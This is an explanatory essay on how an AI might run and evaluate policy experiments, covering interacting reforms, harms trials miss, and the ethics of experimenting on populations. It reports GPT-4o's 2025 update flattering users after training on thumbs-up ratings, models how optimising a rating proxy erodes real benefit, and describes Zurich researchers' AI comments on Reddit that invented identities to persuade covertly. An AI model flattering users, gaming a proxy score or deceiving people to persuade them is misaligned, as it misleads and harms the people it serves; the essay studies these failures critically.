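With easier dismissal alone, more people lose their jobs and fall into poverty. With generous benefits alone, employers still hesitate to hire anyone they can't later dismiss, so people spend longer out of work at the taxpayer's expense. With both reforms, employers hire more readily and people who lose a job can afford to look for a suitable one. If $x$ and $y$ equal 1 when the country adopts easier dismissal and generous benefits, and 0 otherwise, the index is

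$$100 - 6x - 3y + 17xy.$$

An AI that tried one reform at a time would reject both and never discover the gain of 17 from combining them.

Gaus (2018) imagines a society that can use markets, bureaucracy or democratic votes to decide each of four things: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. That makes $3^4 = 81$ possible arrangements. The society currently leaves public goods to a bureaucracy and everything else to markets, and democratic socialists give this a score of 50 for justice. Their ideal, which scores 100, would keep the market for private goods and put the other three to a vote.

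Putting only public goods to a vote would bring the society closer to that ideal. But incomes would still depend on markets, and the rich might use their wealth to control the vote, so justice could fall to 40. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes would move the society further from the ideal but might raise justice to 60. An AI that always took the best available step would choose the bureaucracy. Gaus calls the conflict between immediate improvement and progress towards the ideal "The Choice".

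He borrows a model from biology in which an organism has $N$ genes, and each gene's contribution to its fitness depends on $K$ others. If $K$ is zero, changing one gene at a time can lead to the best combination. As $K$ grows, there are more combinations that no single change can improve, even though a better one exists. The country where dismissal is hard and benefits are low is stuck in one of these combinations.

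Gaus does not conclude that societies should head straight for their ideal. People understand arrangements close to their own far better than distant ones, so they may be wrong about the ideal and may revise it as they get closer. He thinks people who see the problem differently can help, since they may notice a better option nearby. Räikkä (2017) replies that a society can often pursue local improvements and its ideal at the same time. That seems right when the reforms interact only weakly, but it would not help the country in the table unless it tried both reforms at once.

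The AI could look for such combinations by assigning some districts to each reform alone, some to both and some to neither. This becomes difficult as the number of reforms grows. Ten reforms form 45 pairs, so a model with a baseline, every reform and every pair has 56 terms, more than there are American states. China's special economic zones, such as Shenzhen, instead try a whole bundle of policies in one place. If a zone prospers, the government still won't know which policies were responsible, which is the confusion Popper wanted to avoid.

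### Which institutions could an AI compare?

An AI could compare institutions well when many separate bodies can adopt them, the effects appear quickly and a bad choice is easy to reverse. Examples include how schools hire teachers, how courts schedule hearings and how housing cooperatives elect their boards. With thousands of schools or cooperatives, the AI could also test many pairs of rules.

The AI would do worse with regional welfare systems, land ownership or the tax powers of local government. Some countries have hundreds of regions that could take part, and choosing them by lottery would improve on China's method. If the county finance reform had started in randomly chosen counties, the losses in poorer counties could have shown up in the first few rounds. The AI could also ask the government to guarantee a new system for 20 years, so that people would plan around it. But the AI would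 then have to wait up to 20 years for the full results.

An AI could not run a useful trial of a national constitution, a national currency or the nationwide abolition of private property, because the trial would cover one country, with only that country's past for comparison. The AI could study other countries that had made similar changes, but they would not have made them at random. It could also test parts of a constitution, for example by giving towns different voting rules, though Gaus's argument implies that a rule may work differently once the rest of the constitution changes. If the AI recommended only what it had tested, it would leave a country's largest institutions as they are, even if they were bad.

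## Which harms does a chosen measure miss?

The AI in the welfare example judged its two rules by household income after one year. Suppose the work rule also pushed many parents into night shifts, and their children left school earlier as a result. The AI would still have reported a gain of $1,000 per household, because it didn't measure the children's schooling.

A trial can miss a harm that appears after the researchers stop measuring, or one so rare that nobody in the trial suffers it. It can also miss harms to people outside the trial and kinds of harm that nobody thought to record. People disagree about what counts as a harm, but trials can miss even the harms that everyone would recognise.

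### Harm that appears decades later

In 1935 the physician Richard Clarke Cabot founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study to find out whether a friendly adult could keep boys out of trouble. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, call it the first randomized experiment in criminology. Psychologists rated 650 boys from working-class parts of two Massachusetts cities on 142 variables and matched them in 325 pairs. With a few exceptions, the boy in each pair who got a counsellor was chosen at random. The counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They helped with schoolwork, took the boys on trips and advised their parents. Wartime shortages cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942 and ended the programme in 1945.

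Early results showed no clear benefit or harm from the counselling. By 1948, 96 of the boys with counsellors had appeared in court, compared with 92 of the others. By 1956, 107 of the boys with counsellors had been convicted of a serious crime, compared with 95 of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again in the 1970s, when they were in their forties. Her son, who helped with the search, recalls in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that some of them called the mentoring one of the best things in their lives. Two-thirds of the men who'd had counsellors told McCord the programme had helped them.

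The comparison with the other men did not support them. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) summarises McCord's findings. Equal numbers in each group had a criminal conviction, but among men with a record, 78 per cent of those who had had counsellors had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67 per cent of those who had not. Men from the programme also reported more alcoholism and stress-related illness, and 29 per cent of them had white-collar or professional jobs, compared with 43 per cent of the other men. McCord was so surprised that she redid the analysis from scratch.

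The men were in a poor position to judge the effect of the counselling, because none of them knew how his life would have gone without it. They may also have been grateful to a counsellor who had been kind to them, whatever happened later.

The evidence of harm is weaker than its fame suggests. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so some could look worse by chance. If a researcher tests 20 unrelated outcomes of a programme that does nothing, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant harm. Several bad results are less likely than one to be due to chance, but drinking, illness and poor jobs tend to occur together, so they are not independent evidence. Fewer than half of the men she located answered the questionnaire. Gottfredson also found that the boys without counsellors had started out slightly better off on 19 of 20 background measures.

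One of the most serious findings was that men from the programme were more likely to have died before the age of 35. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, searched death records 72 years after the programme ended and found no statistically significant difference in deaths. By then, 91 per cent of the men from the programme and 85 per cent of the others had died. When the survivors are between 84 and 92, almost everyone in both groups has died, so the men's ages at death are more informative than these shares. At any given age, the estimated death rate was 18 per cent higher among men from the programme, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. This interval is compatible with both no effect and a serious increase in the death rate.

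If the programme did do harm, its summer camps may have been responsible, though they were a minor part of it. Almost half of the boys with counsellors went to camp, where they could impress one another with stories of breaking rules. Psychologists call this "deviancy training". McCord and her colleagues found that boys who went more than once were far more likely than their matched partners to turn out badly, by a ratio of ten to one, while boys who went only once were not. But the counsellors chose who went, so they may have sent boys who were already in trouble.

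### An answer that changed with time

In the Moving to Opportunity experiment, longer follow-up revealed a benefit. Between 1994 and 1998, the American housing department enrolled 4,604 families who lived in public or subsidised housing in very poor areas of five cities. A lottery divided the families into three groups. The first got vouchers towards private rent, which they could use only in areas with poverty rates below 10 per cent for the first year. The second got ordinary vouchers, and the third got none.

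Early studies found that moving improved adults' physical and mental health, but not the earnings of adults or older children. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, linked the families to tax records up to 2012 and grouped the children by their age at the lottery.

| Age at the lottery | Effect of being offered a restricted voucher on yearly income as an adult |
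|---|---|
| Under 13 | +$1,624 |
| 13 to 18 | −$967 (not statistically significant) |

Only 48 per cent of the younger children's families used the voucher. For children who moved with it, Chetty and colleagues estimate the gain at $3,477, or 31 per cent of the average income in the group without vouchers. They also report that they would have found no effect if they had used data only up to 2008 and had not separated children by age.

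The earlier researchers could not measure the younger children's adult earnings because those children had not grown up yet. They could only measure those of the children who had been oldest when they moved. Waiting longer made the estimate more precise and also added the younger children, who had gained most. An AI that judged the vouchers in 2008 would probably have dropped the program.

An AI that waited until 2012 could have made a different mistake by looking only at the average effect. With equal numbers of younger and older children, that average would be a gain of about $330, and the AI might have urged every family to move, including those with teenagers.

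Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving does a one-off harm, such as the loss of friends, and brings a benefit for each year of childhood spent in the new area. The younger group were eight years old on average and the older group fifteen, so they had about ten and three years of childhood left. A straight line through the two estimates gives a benefit of about $370 for each year and a one-off harm of about $2,080, so the benefit would outweigh the harm for children with more than 5.6 years left, or those younger than about twelve. These figures are rough because the estimate for teenagers is very uncertain and the experiment can't separate the harm of moving from the benefit of the new area.

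Splitting a trial into subgroups often produces findings by luck, as does testing many outcomes. Chetty and colleagues had better protection against this than McCord. They had predicted larger gains for younger children before returning to the data, based on a separate study of more than five million families who moved. They also calculated that chance would produce results as strong as theirs for the younger children less than 1 per cent of the time, even allowing for all the subgroups researchers had examined.

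### Harm too rare to appear in the trial

Suppose 1,000 people try a policy and none of them suffers some severe harm, such as losing their home because of it. If the true risk is $p$, the chance that a trial of $n$ people contains no cases is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest risk that a clean result reasonably allows, we can set this chance to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

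With 1,000 people the limit is 0.3 per cent, which would be 150,000 people in a country of 50 million. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who read about or report a series of operations with no deaths.

The rule gives an upper limit, and the most likely figure is lower. If the AI starts by treating every risk as equally likely, as in the example of Thompson sampling, its updated estimate averages about 0.1 per cent, or 50,000 people. If it also has experience of similar policies, equivalent to one case among 10,000 people, its estimate falls to one in 11,000, or about 4,500 people. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) favours using such experience and warns that deliberately cautious limits can backfire in later calculations. That is good advice for a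 familiar operation, but it helps less with a policy nobody has tried, because the AI would have to guess which past policies were similar.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding up cautious limits is also misleading. Suppose researchers watch for ten different harms in a trial of 1,000 people and find none. Since nobody suffered any of the ten, applying the rule once to all of them together gives a limit of 0.3 per cent on the share of people who could suffer at least one. Adding ten separate limits of 0.3 per cent would give 3 per cent.

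Rare harms are harder to detect if they also happen without the policy. Suppose one person in 1,000 loses their home each year without a policy, and the policy doubles that risk. In a country of 50 million, that would mean 50,000 more people losing their homes each year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial would need about 23,500 people with the policy and as many without it. Very few of the trials described so far were that large.

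An AI that runs thousands of trials would have an advantage here. If five million people across its trials had tried the same policy and none had suffered a harm that only the policy could cause, the rule of three would limit the expected number of cases to 30 in a country of 50 million. But all the trials would have to record the harm. An AI that tested a different policy on every thousand people would know little about any one policy's rare harms.

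### Harm to people outside the trial

Evaluations of programmes for poor families naturally measure what happens to those families, so they can miss harm to others. In *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children*, Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied children in the Philippines who were not eligible for a cash-transfer programme but lived in villages that received it. The programme raised the proportion of these children who were stunted (very short for their age, usually because of poor nutrition) by 11 percentage points, an increase of 34 per cent. The effect was still there two and a half years after the programme began.

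Higher food prices seem to have been the cause. Families with more money bought more perishable food, and its price rose in some markets. Families who got no money had to pay the higher prices too. The harm was greater in remote villages and where the programme brought in more money relative to the village's income. Fresh food is hard to bring in from far away, so local supply can't easily keep up with a sudden rise in spending.

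In Kenya, by contrast, Egger and colleagues found that cash transfers helped neighbours and barely raised prices. World Bank (2019) also mentions research on a programme in Malawi, which found more food insecurity among people who received nothing. An AI would therefore have to measure how transfers affect neighbours, rather than assume that they always gain or always lose.

As with job coaching, a comparison inside a village counts the neighbours' loss as part of the programme's success, and this can hide a net harm. Suppose 60 per cent of a village's children are eligible for a cash programme, and it cuts stunting among them by 6 points. Among the other 40 per cent, stunting rises by 11 points. If stunting was equally common in both groups at the start, comparing them afterwards shows an advantage of 17 points for the eligible children. But the change for the village as a whole is

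$$0.6 \times (-6) + 0.4 \times 11 = +0.8,$$

so slightly more children are stunted than before. Comparing whole villages would reveal this only if the AI also measured the families who were never meant to benefit.

### Harm of a kind nobody measured

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened, through a process similar to the AI's loop.

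OpenAI trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, as in Democratic AI. It rewarded responses using a score that combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct and whether it was safe. In this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so this may be Gaus's problem in reverse, where several apparent improvements together make things worse.

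Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and a small A/B test, which compared the reactions of users who got the new model with those of other users. Both looked good. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged flattery. The company had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, yet none of its pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI chose to trust the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

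OpenAI's A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped to train the model. If people tend to approve of responses that agree with them, that preference would raise the model's score in both training and the test. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have removed this bias.

OpenAI also says that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Flattery could do much more damage in an answer to someone who is thinking of leaving their family than in an answer about a recipe. The episode is good evidence that the tests missed a kind of behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about the damage that behaviour caused, because OpenAI doesn't estimate in its account how many people the update hurt.

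### Why harder optimization widens the gap

A user's rating is a proxy, a measure that stands in for something harder to observe, such as whether the answer helped the user. In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments rely on them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." For example, the loan officers in Bangladesh apparently met their targets by lending to people who would have travelled anyway.

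Part of the problem comes from choosing the highest score. Write a policy's score as

$$S = V + E,$$

where $V$ is its true value and $E$ is everything else that affects the score. If $V$ and $E$ are independent, follow normal curves and average zero, we can estimate a policy's true value much as Meager's model does, by multiplying its score by the share of the variation that comes from $V$. Suppose $V$ and $E$ both have a variance of 1, so half of any score is real. The best of 10 policies will score about 2.2 on average and have a true value of about 1.1. The best of 1,000 will score about 4.6 and have a true value of about 2.3. Searching harder finds a better policy, but the gap between its score and its value more than doubles.

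This error resembles the luck that makes the best of many small trials look better than it is, but larger trials don't reduce it. A model that flatters people will get undeserved approval every time researchers repeat the trial, while luck will vary. The AI could lower its scores by the right amount only if it had sometimes measured the true value too.

In that example, the AI could only choose among existing policies. An AI that can also adjust a policy may keep raising the score after its changes have begun to make people worse off. Suppose a chatbot can agree with its users to a degree $a$, from 0 to 4. The users' average rating is $8a - a^2$, while their actual benefit is $4a - a^2$.

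| Agreeableness | Users' rating | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |

Up to a warmth of 2, ratings and benefits rise together, because a little warmth makes advice easier to take. A researcher who studied only chatbots in that range would find ratings an excellent guide to benefits. A weak optimizer might stop there, but a strong one would continue to 4, where ratings are highest and users' gains have disappeared.

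The same could happen with the work rule. If the AI could adjust the bonus and the basic payment freely, it might find that cutting the basic payment to almost nothing raised average income the most. The few families who could not work would barely affect the average, however badly they fared.

### Ways to catch missed harms, and their limits

An AI could detect late harms by continuing to measure, but it might have to wait decades for them to appear. McCord found records for 98 per cent of her 506 men after years of searching telephone books and official files. Chetty and colleagues used tax records instead, and an AI with access to such records could follow millions of people cheaply. If it waited 30 years after every experiment, though, it would complete three rounds in 90 years, and the society it was studying would have changed by then. The comparison would also end early if the government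 gave everyone the policy after a year.

Economists sometimes use a surrogate index to get an answer sooner. They take older data that include both early measurements and the eventual outcome, and estimate the average outcome $h(x)$ for people with early measurements $x$. In a new trial, they then compare the predicted outcomes of the two groups:

$$\text{predicted effect} = E[h(X)\mid W{=}1] - E[h(X)\mid W{=}0],$$

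where $X$ stands for a person's early measurements and $W$ shows whether the person got the policy. A good index can combine test scores, attendance and health into a forecast of adult earnings years in advance. The forecast is reliable only if the relationship in the older data still holds and the policy affects the eventual outcome entirely through the early measurements.

A trial by Gottfredson in South Carolina in the early 1980s illustrates how the second assumption can fail. School staff gave counselling and tutoring to randomly chosen pupils at risk of academic or behavioural problems. In the first year, 77 per cent of them moved up to the next grade, compared with 70 per cent of the others. Suppose that, in older data, 10 per cent of pupils who move up use drugs and 30 per cent of those held back do. A surrogate index based on grade promotion would then predict that the programme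 would cut drug use from 16 per cent to 14.6 per cent. But the pupils who got the help reported significantly more involvement with drugs than the others. Unless the difference was chance, the programme must have affected drug use in some way that promotion could not capture. More early measurements would help only if one of them captured that effect. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, the early measurement would probably have been how well the boys got on with their counsellors, and they got on very well.

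To detect rare harms, a government can set up a registry where anyone can report a suspected injury from a policy after it has expanded. A registry covers everyone who gets the policy, so a harm that strikes one person in 100,000 could produce 500 reports in a country of 50 million. It works best when the harm is unusual and soon follows the policy. If 50,000 people lose their homes every year anyway, reports from people who lost theirs under the new policy do not show that the policy was to blame. People also report only what they connect with the policy. Hardly any parent in the Philippines whose child was not growing properly would have blamed a neighbour's cash transfer, and probably no man from Cambridge or Somerville blamed his drinking on a summer camp 30 years earlier.

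Open-ended reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. An AI could interview thousands of people about what had changed in their lives and look for recurring complaints. It should include people who did not receive the policy, since they may be the first to notice that eggs cost more. But the two main cases in this section seem to support opposite conclusions about whether to trust what people say. The men in the Cambridge-Somerville study gave reassuring accounts that the records did not support, whereas a few testers at OpenAI had misgivings even though the numbers were reassuring.

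The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the misleading evidence in both cases was the approval of people who had enjoyed what they received. The testers, by contrast, were looking for faults and knew from experience how earlier models behaved. Their unease was too vague to prove anything, but it was a good reason to investigate before the release. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such concerns even when the A/B tests look good. However, some vague concerns will be mistaken, and an AI that dropped every policy somebody felt uneasy about would adopt very few.

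A better use of these reports is to decide what to measure next. OpenAI responded to the episode by adding tests for flattery to its release process. Once a test becomes part of the score, though, a model may learn to flatter people in ways the test does not detect. The AI could keep some measures out of the score and use them only to check the policies it has chosen. But if it discards every policy that fails the check and keeps searching until one passes, it is optimizing for the check too.

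## When may a population be experimented on, and by whom?

If the AI's work rule pushes parents into night shifts and their children leave school early, families in 100 districts are harmed. None of them agreed to take part in the trial, and they could escape the rule only by moving away. Medicine has long-standing standards for experiments that may hurt people, but those standards fit policy trials badly.

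### Standards from medicine

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares some social experiments with medical studies in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. It reviews medical standards such as informed consent, fair selection of participants and independent review. Doctors who run trials also rely on equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better.

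Informed consent means that people understand the risks, agree freely and can leave at any time. A patient who refuses an experimental drug gets the usual treatment instead, but a household in a work-rule district has no alternative, because the work rule is the law there. If the AI let households choose, those who expected to earn the bonus would pick the work rule, and the selection bias that the lottery removed would return.

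Sen and colleagues list four conditions under which American rules let an ethics board waive consent: the research must carry no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and researchers should inform people afterwards where appropriate. The welfare trial would probably fail the first condition, since the poorer half of households had $2,000 a year less under the work rule. But the 2018 version of the rules also lets a board waive consent for research on public benefit programmes, whatever the risk, if state or local officials run or approve the research and it would be impracticable without the waiver. Federal studies of such programmes can be exempt from most of the rules.

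Equipoise is easier to judge in medicine, because doctors mostly agree on what counts as a better result. In the welfare example, two experts could agree on every income in the table and still disagree about which rule is better. Equipoise is also sometimes too strict. A poor family is clearly better off with $1,000 than without it, so taken literally, equipoise would forbid the Kenyan cash trial, even though the charity could not afford to pay everyone.

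Fair selection requires that the people who bear the risks also stand to benefit, and that researchers don't choose people because they can't refuse. A trial that assigns whole districts includes everyone who lives there, so it can't exclude frail people individually as a drug trial can.

Independent review is weaker in policy trials because a board usually has power over the researchers but not over the government whose policy they study. If the board objects, the government can introduce the policy anyway, without a control group.

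### Disconnecting water in Nairobi

In 2014 Nairobi's water company began connecting compounds in informal settlements to piped water and, later, sewers. A compound is a plot whose owner typically rents out several rooms. Each connection cost about $1,100. A World Bank grant paid $750 and the owner borrowed the rest. By 2018 owners were paying less than half of what they owed. Their contracts allowed the company to cut off anyone who fell behind. Although 82 per cent of owners had fallen behind, the company disconnected them haphazardly.

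*Financing Municipal Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Informal Settlements* (Coville, Galiani and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of stricter enforcement. A lottery chose streets, then chose 327 of 649 heavily indebted compounds within them to receive disconnection notices. Owners had two weeks to pay, agree on a payment plan or plead hardship. The water company eventually disconnected 96 compounds.

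Within a month, about 41 per cent of the owners assigned a notice had paid something, compared with 11 per cent of similar owners on streets without notices. Over nine months they paid about $9 more each. Coville and colleagues found no significant effect on tenants' access to water or mental well-being.

The trial caused an outcry, partly because many of the people who lost their water did not owe the money. About three-quarters of the disconnected compounds had tenants, most of whom paid for water through their rent. If those compounds were typical, roughly 1,000 tenants temporarily lost their piped supply. Devex's *A new research experiment in Kenya raises questions about ethics* quotes the political scientist Raul Pacheco-Vega, who objected that the trial was designed to find out whether disconnections would cause a political backlash, not to improve anyone's life.

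Other critics thought the bills themselves were unfair. Africa Is Country's *When economists shut off your water* (2023) describes customers in one settlement who had to keep repaying their connection loans while their taps ran dry for weeks or months. "You pay for air," one man said. The trial's data support this complaint, since only about a third of the compounds eligible for disconnection had received water in the week before the company's 2018 survey. Many tenants therefore also had less to lose from a disconnection.

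Coville and colleagues respond that owners had accepted the penalty in writing, that the company contacted each owner at least five times, and that tenants could buy water from nearby kiosks. Two ethics boards approved the trial. The researchers also argue that the trial reduced disconnections, since the company cut off only 2.9 per cent of customers in the study, compared with 8 per cent of compounds in two settlements outside it. That comparison is relevant to whether the trial made the settlements as a whole worse off, although the 8 per cent may include older disconnections. It understates the risk to the people the lottery picked, because the 2.9 per cent counts all 3,253 accounts in the study, whereas 29 per cent of the 327 compounds assigned a notice were disconnected.

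The evidence that tenants came to no harm is also limited, because the researchers interviewed them about nine months later, when the company had reconnected most of the compounds. Even then, the share of compounds with a working connection was 3 percentage points lower in the group with notices, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 11 points lower to 5 points higher. The owners had agreed to disconnection as a penalty but not to a lottery over who would suffer it, and the tenants had signed no agreement with the company.

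### Facebook's news feeds

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to find out whether emotions spread online. Its software, which already chose which posts people saw, hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. This effect is tiny, and the words people post only roughly indicate how they feel. But a tiny average effect could hide a larger one on someone with depression, and the researchers did not screen out people with depression.

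The researchers published the results in 2014 and said users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. Journalists then found that the policy had not mentioned research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University researchers had helped design the study and analyse the results, but the university had decided its ethics board did not need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal later published a statement of concern that users might not have given informed consent or had a chance to opt out. The journal added that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rules. Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who led the study, apologised for how the article had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused.

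### Covert persuasion on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without telling anyone. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their summary of the experiment, reports that they randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. A generic model saw only the post. A personalised model also received a profile of the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. A third model was trained on past comments that had won deltas.

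| Source of comments | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Generic model | 17% |
| Personalised model | 18% |
| Model trained on past winners | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

These rates come from 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers commented on, because they excluded posts that people later deleted. If posters who kept their original view were more likely to delete their posts, the rates are too high. Profiling people, perhaps the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no detectable difference.

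The experiment also can't show how much of the AI's success came from good arguments, because the AI invented personal stories that might have won a human more deltas too. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that the AI claimed a personal or professional identity in 43 per cent of them. The forum's volunteer moderators reported in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that it posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

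The Zurich researchers said that telling users would have made the study unworkable, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They have a point, since it is useful to know how well covert persuasion works, and anyone who uses AI to manipulate voters will not ask permission. They reported that no user had suspected the comments were AI-written. However, a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers revealed them (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

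The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) also quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they were debating other people. Individual consent would not fully protect that trust, because even if every poster in the trial had agreed to take part, other members would have wondered which of their opponents were real.

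Independent review failed at several points. The university's ethics committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers then switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the models' instructions even stated that users had given informed consent.

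After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but judged that the risks had been minimal. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. In 2025 the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

### Is it inconsistent to object only to the test?

Governments and companies impose untested policies all the time, usually with less protest than these experiments provoked. The legal scholar Michelle Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion". Meyer (2015) argues that running an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing policy A on everyone by intuition. The Living Library's *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, a repost of a newspaper article she wrote with Christopher Chabris, applies the argument to Facebook, which launched a radically new way for people to share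 emotional information without anyone knowing how it would affect their moods.

Suppose a government must choose between two policies for a million people. It knows that one is harmful but has no idea which. If it picks one by intuition, the expected number of people harmed is 500,000. If it first tries each policy on 5,000 people and the harm shows up, it harms 5,000 people and spares the rest. Someone who accepts the first procedure and rejects the second seems to care more about avoiding an experiment than about avoiding harm.

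In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues tested whether people think this way. Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) describes some of them. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps and can print the steps on their badges or on a poster. People rated trying both and comparing the results as less appropriate than choosing either one. They reacted similarly to a doctor who compared two drugs, although participants had no reason to prefer either drug.

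Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition*. In six studies of corporate experiments, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it. If they found all the policies acceptable, they accepted the experiment too, even when it involved deception or a lack of consent.

The disagreement is partly about statistics. Suppose half of the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 1, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy then averages 3. If everyone gives the experiment a 2, it averages less than either policy, yet everyone prefers it to the policy they like least. *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) tested seven of Meyer's nine scenarios and reports that correcting for this removes the aversion in all seven. Meyer's side replies that people who hear about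 a new policy seldom know what the alternative was, so comparing ratings from separate groups of people is more realistic.

Further studies have not settled the matter. Mazar and colleagues replicated one of the original studies but found little sign of aversion in six variations, and concluded that it was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the variations changed too much, for example by asking people to rate several hospitals instead of one. Some people probably dislike experiments as such in some situations, but this seems unlikely to explain most public anger about them.

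*Critical Condition* better explains the protests over Nairobi and Reddit. Many critics of the water trial objected to cutting off tenants at all, whether or not a lottery chose them. Few people would want a forum full of bots that pretend to be rape survivors, even if nobody was collecting data.

Meyer's argument works best when the experimenter has the right to impose either policy and would otherwise impose one of them. The Nairobi trial comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since the company was already disconnecting people and planned to disconnect more. The argument is weaker for the Facebook study. Facebook could change its feed as it liked, but it had no plan to hide cheerful posts from everyone, so some users got a worse feed only because of the experiment. The argument fails for the Zurich study, because the researchers had no right to put undisclosed bots on the forum.

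There is also a valid political reason to worry about trials. A bad policy that applies to everyone will draw loud complaints from rich and influential people, whereas officials can more easily ignore the people affected by a trial confined to informal settlements.

### When may a government randomize?

The philosopher Douglas MacKay has adapted the medical standards to governments. In 2018, he and Chakrabarti argued that a government may run a policy trial without consent if the institution in charge has a right to rule over that area of policy and the data collection does not violate anyone's autonomy rights. A legitimate government may change a benefit without asking each recipient, so it may also change the benefit in half of its districts. But it may not secretly read people's messages to see how they respond to the change.

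MacKay also replaces ordinary equipoise with "policy equipoise", which requires that experts be uncertain whether each policy in the trial is worse than the best proven policy the government could attain and sustain by morally acceptable means. This permits the Kenyan cash trial, because paying everyone was not affordable. It would forbid a government from withholding a proven vaccine that it could easily supply to everyone.

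Coville and colleagues cite MacKay in defence of the Nairobi trial. They argue that free water was not sustainable, because the company had borrowed money on the assumption that customers would pay, and that nobody knew whether the benefits of enforcement would outweigh its costs. But MacKay's principle depends on what counts as attainable, and here a more reliable supply was the obvious alternative. The researchers considered testing a more reliable supply but decided that the layout of the pipes made such a trial impossible. That is a good reason not to run the trial, but it does not show that the company could not have improved the supply before enforcing the bills.

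The 299 compounds that received notices owed an average of only $76 for water and sewerage, or about $23,000 in total. The company could perhaps have forgiven those debts, but other owners might then have stopped paying, and most were already behind. The notices raised only about an extra $3,000 over nine months, so what the company learned was probably worth more to it than the money. That makes it more important for the people who took the risk to benefit from the knowledge. Coville and colleagues say the research was meant to improve services in the same settlements.

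A lottery can be fair even though two owners on the same street with the same debt may get different treatment, because each had the same chance of being picked. Under the old system, officials decided whom to disconnect, which gave them an opportunity to demand bribes.

### What changes when an AI is the experimenter?

Suppose a government lets the AI run 5,000 trials. Ethics boards usually judge trials one at a time, and each of these might look nearly harmless. But imagine a household that lives under 50 of them at once. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaving the household seriously worse off, the chance that at least one does so is

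$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

An adaptive experiment would spare some households harm by moving them off bad policies early, but it would not limit the total risk each household faces across trials. The AI could limit that risk by keeping a running total for each household and leaving households out of new trials once they reached a cap. Human researchers seldom know which other trials their participants are in, so an AI that coordinated all the trials could protect people better.

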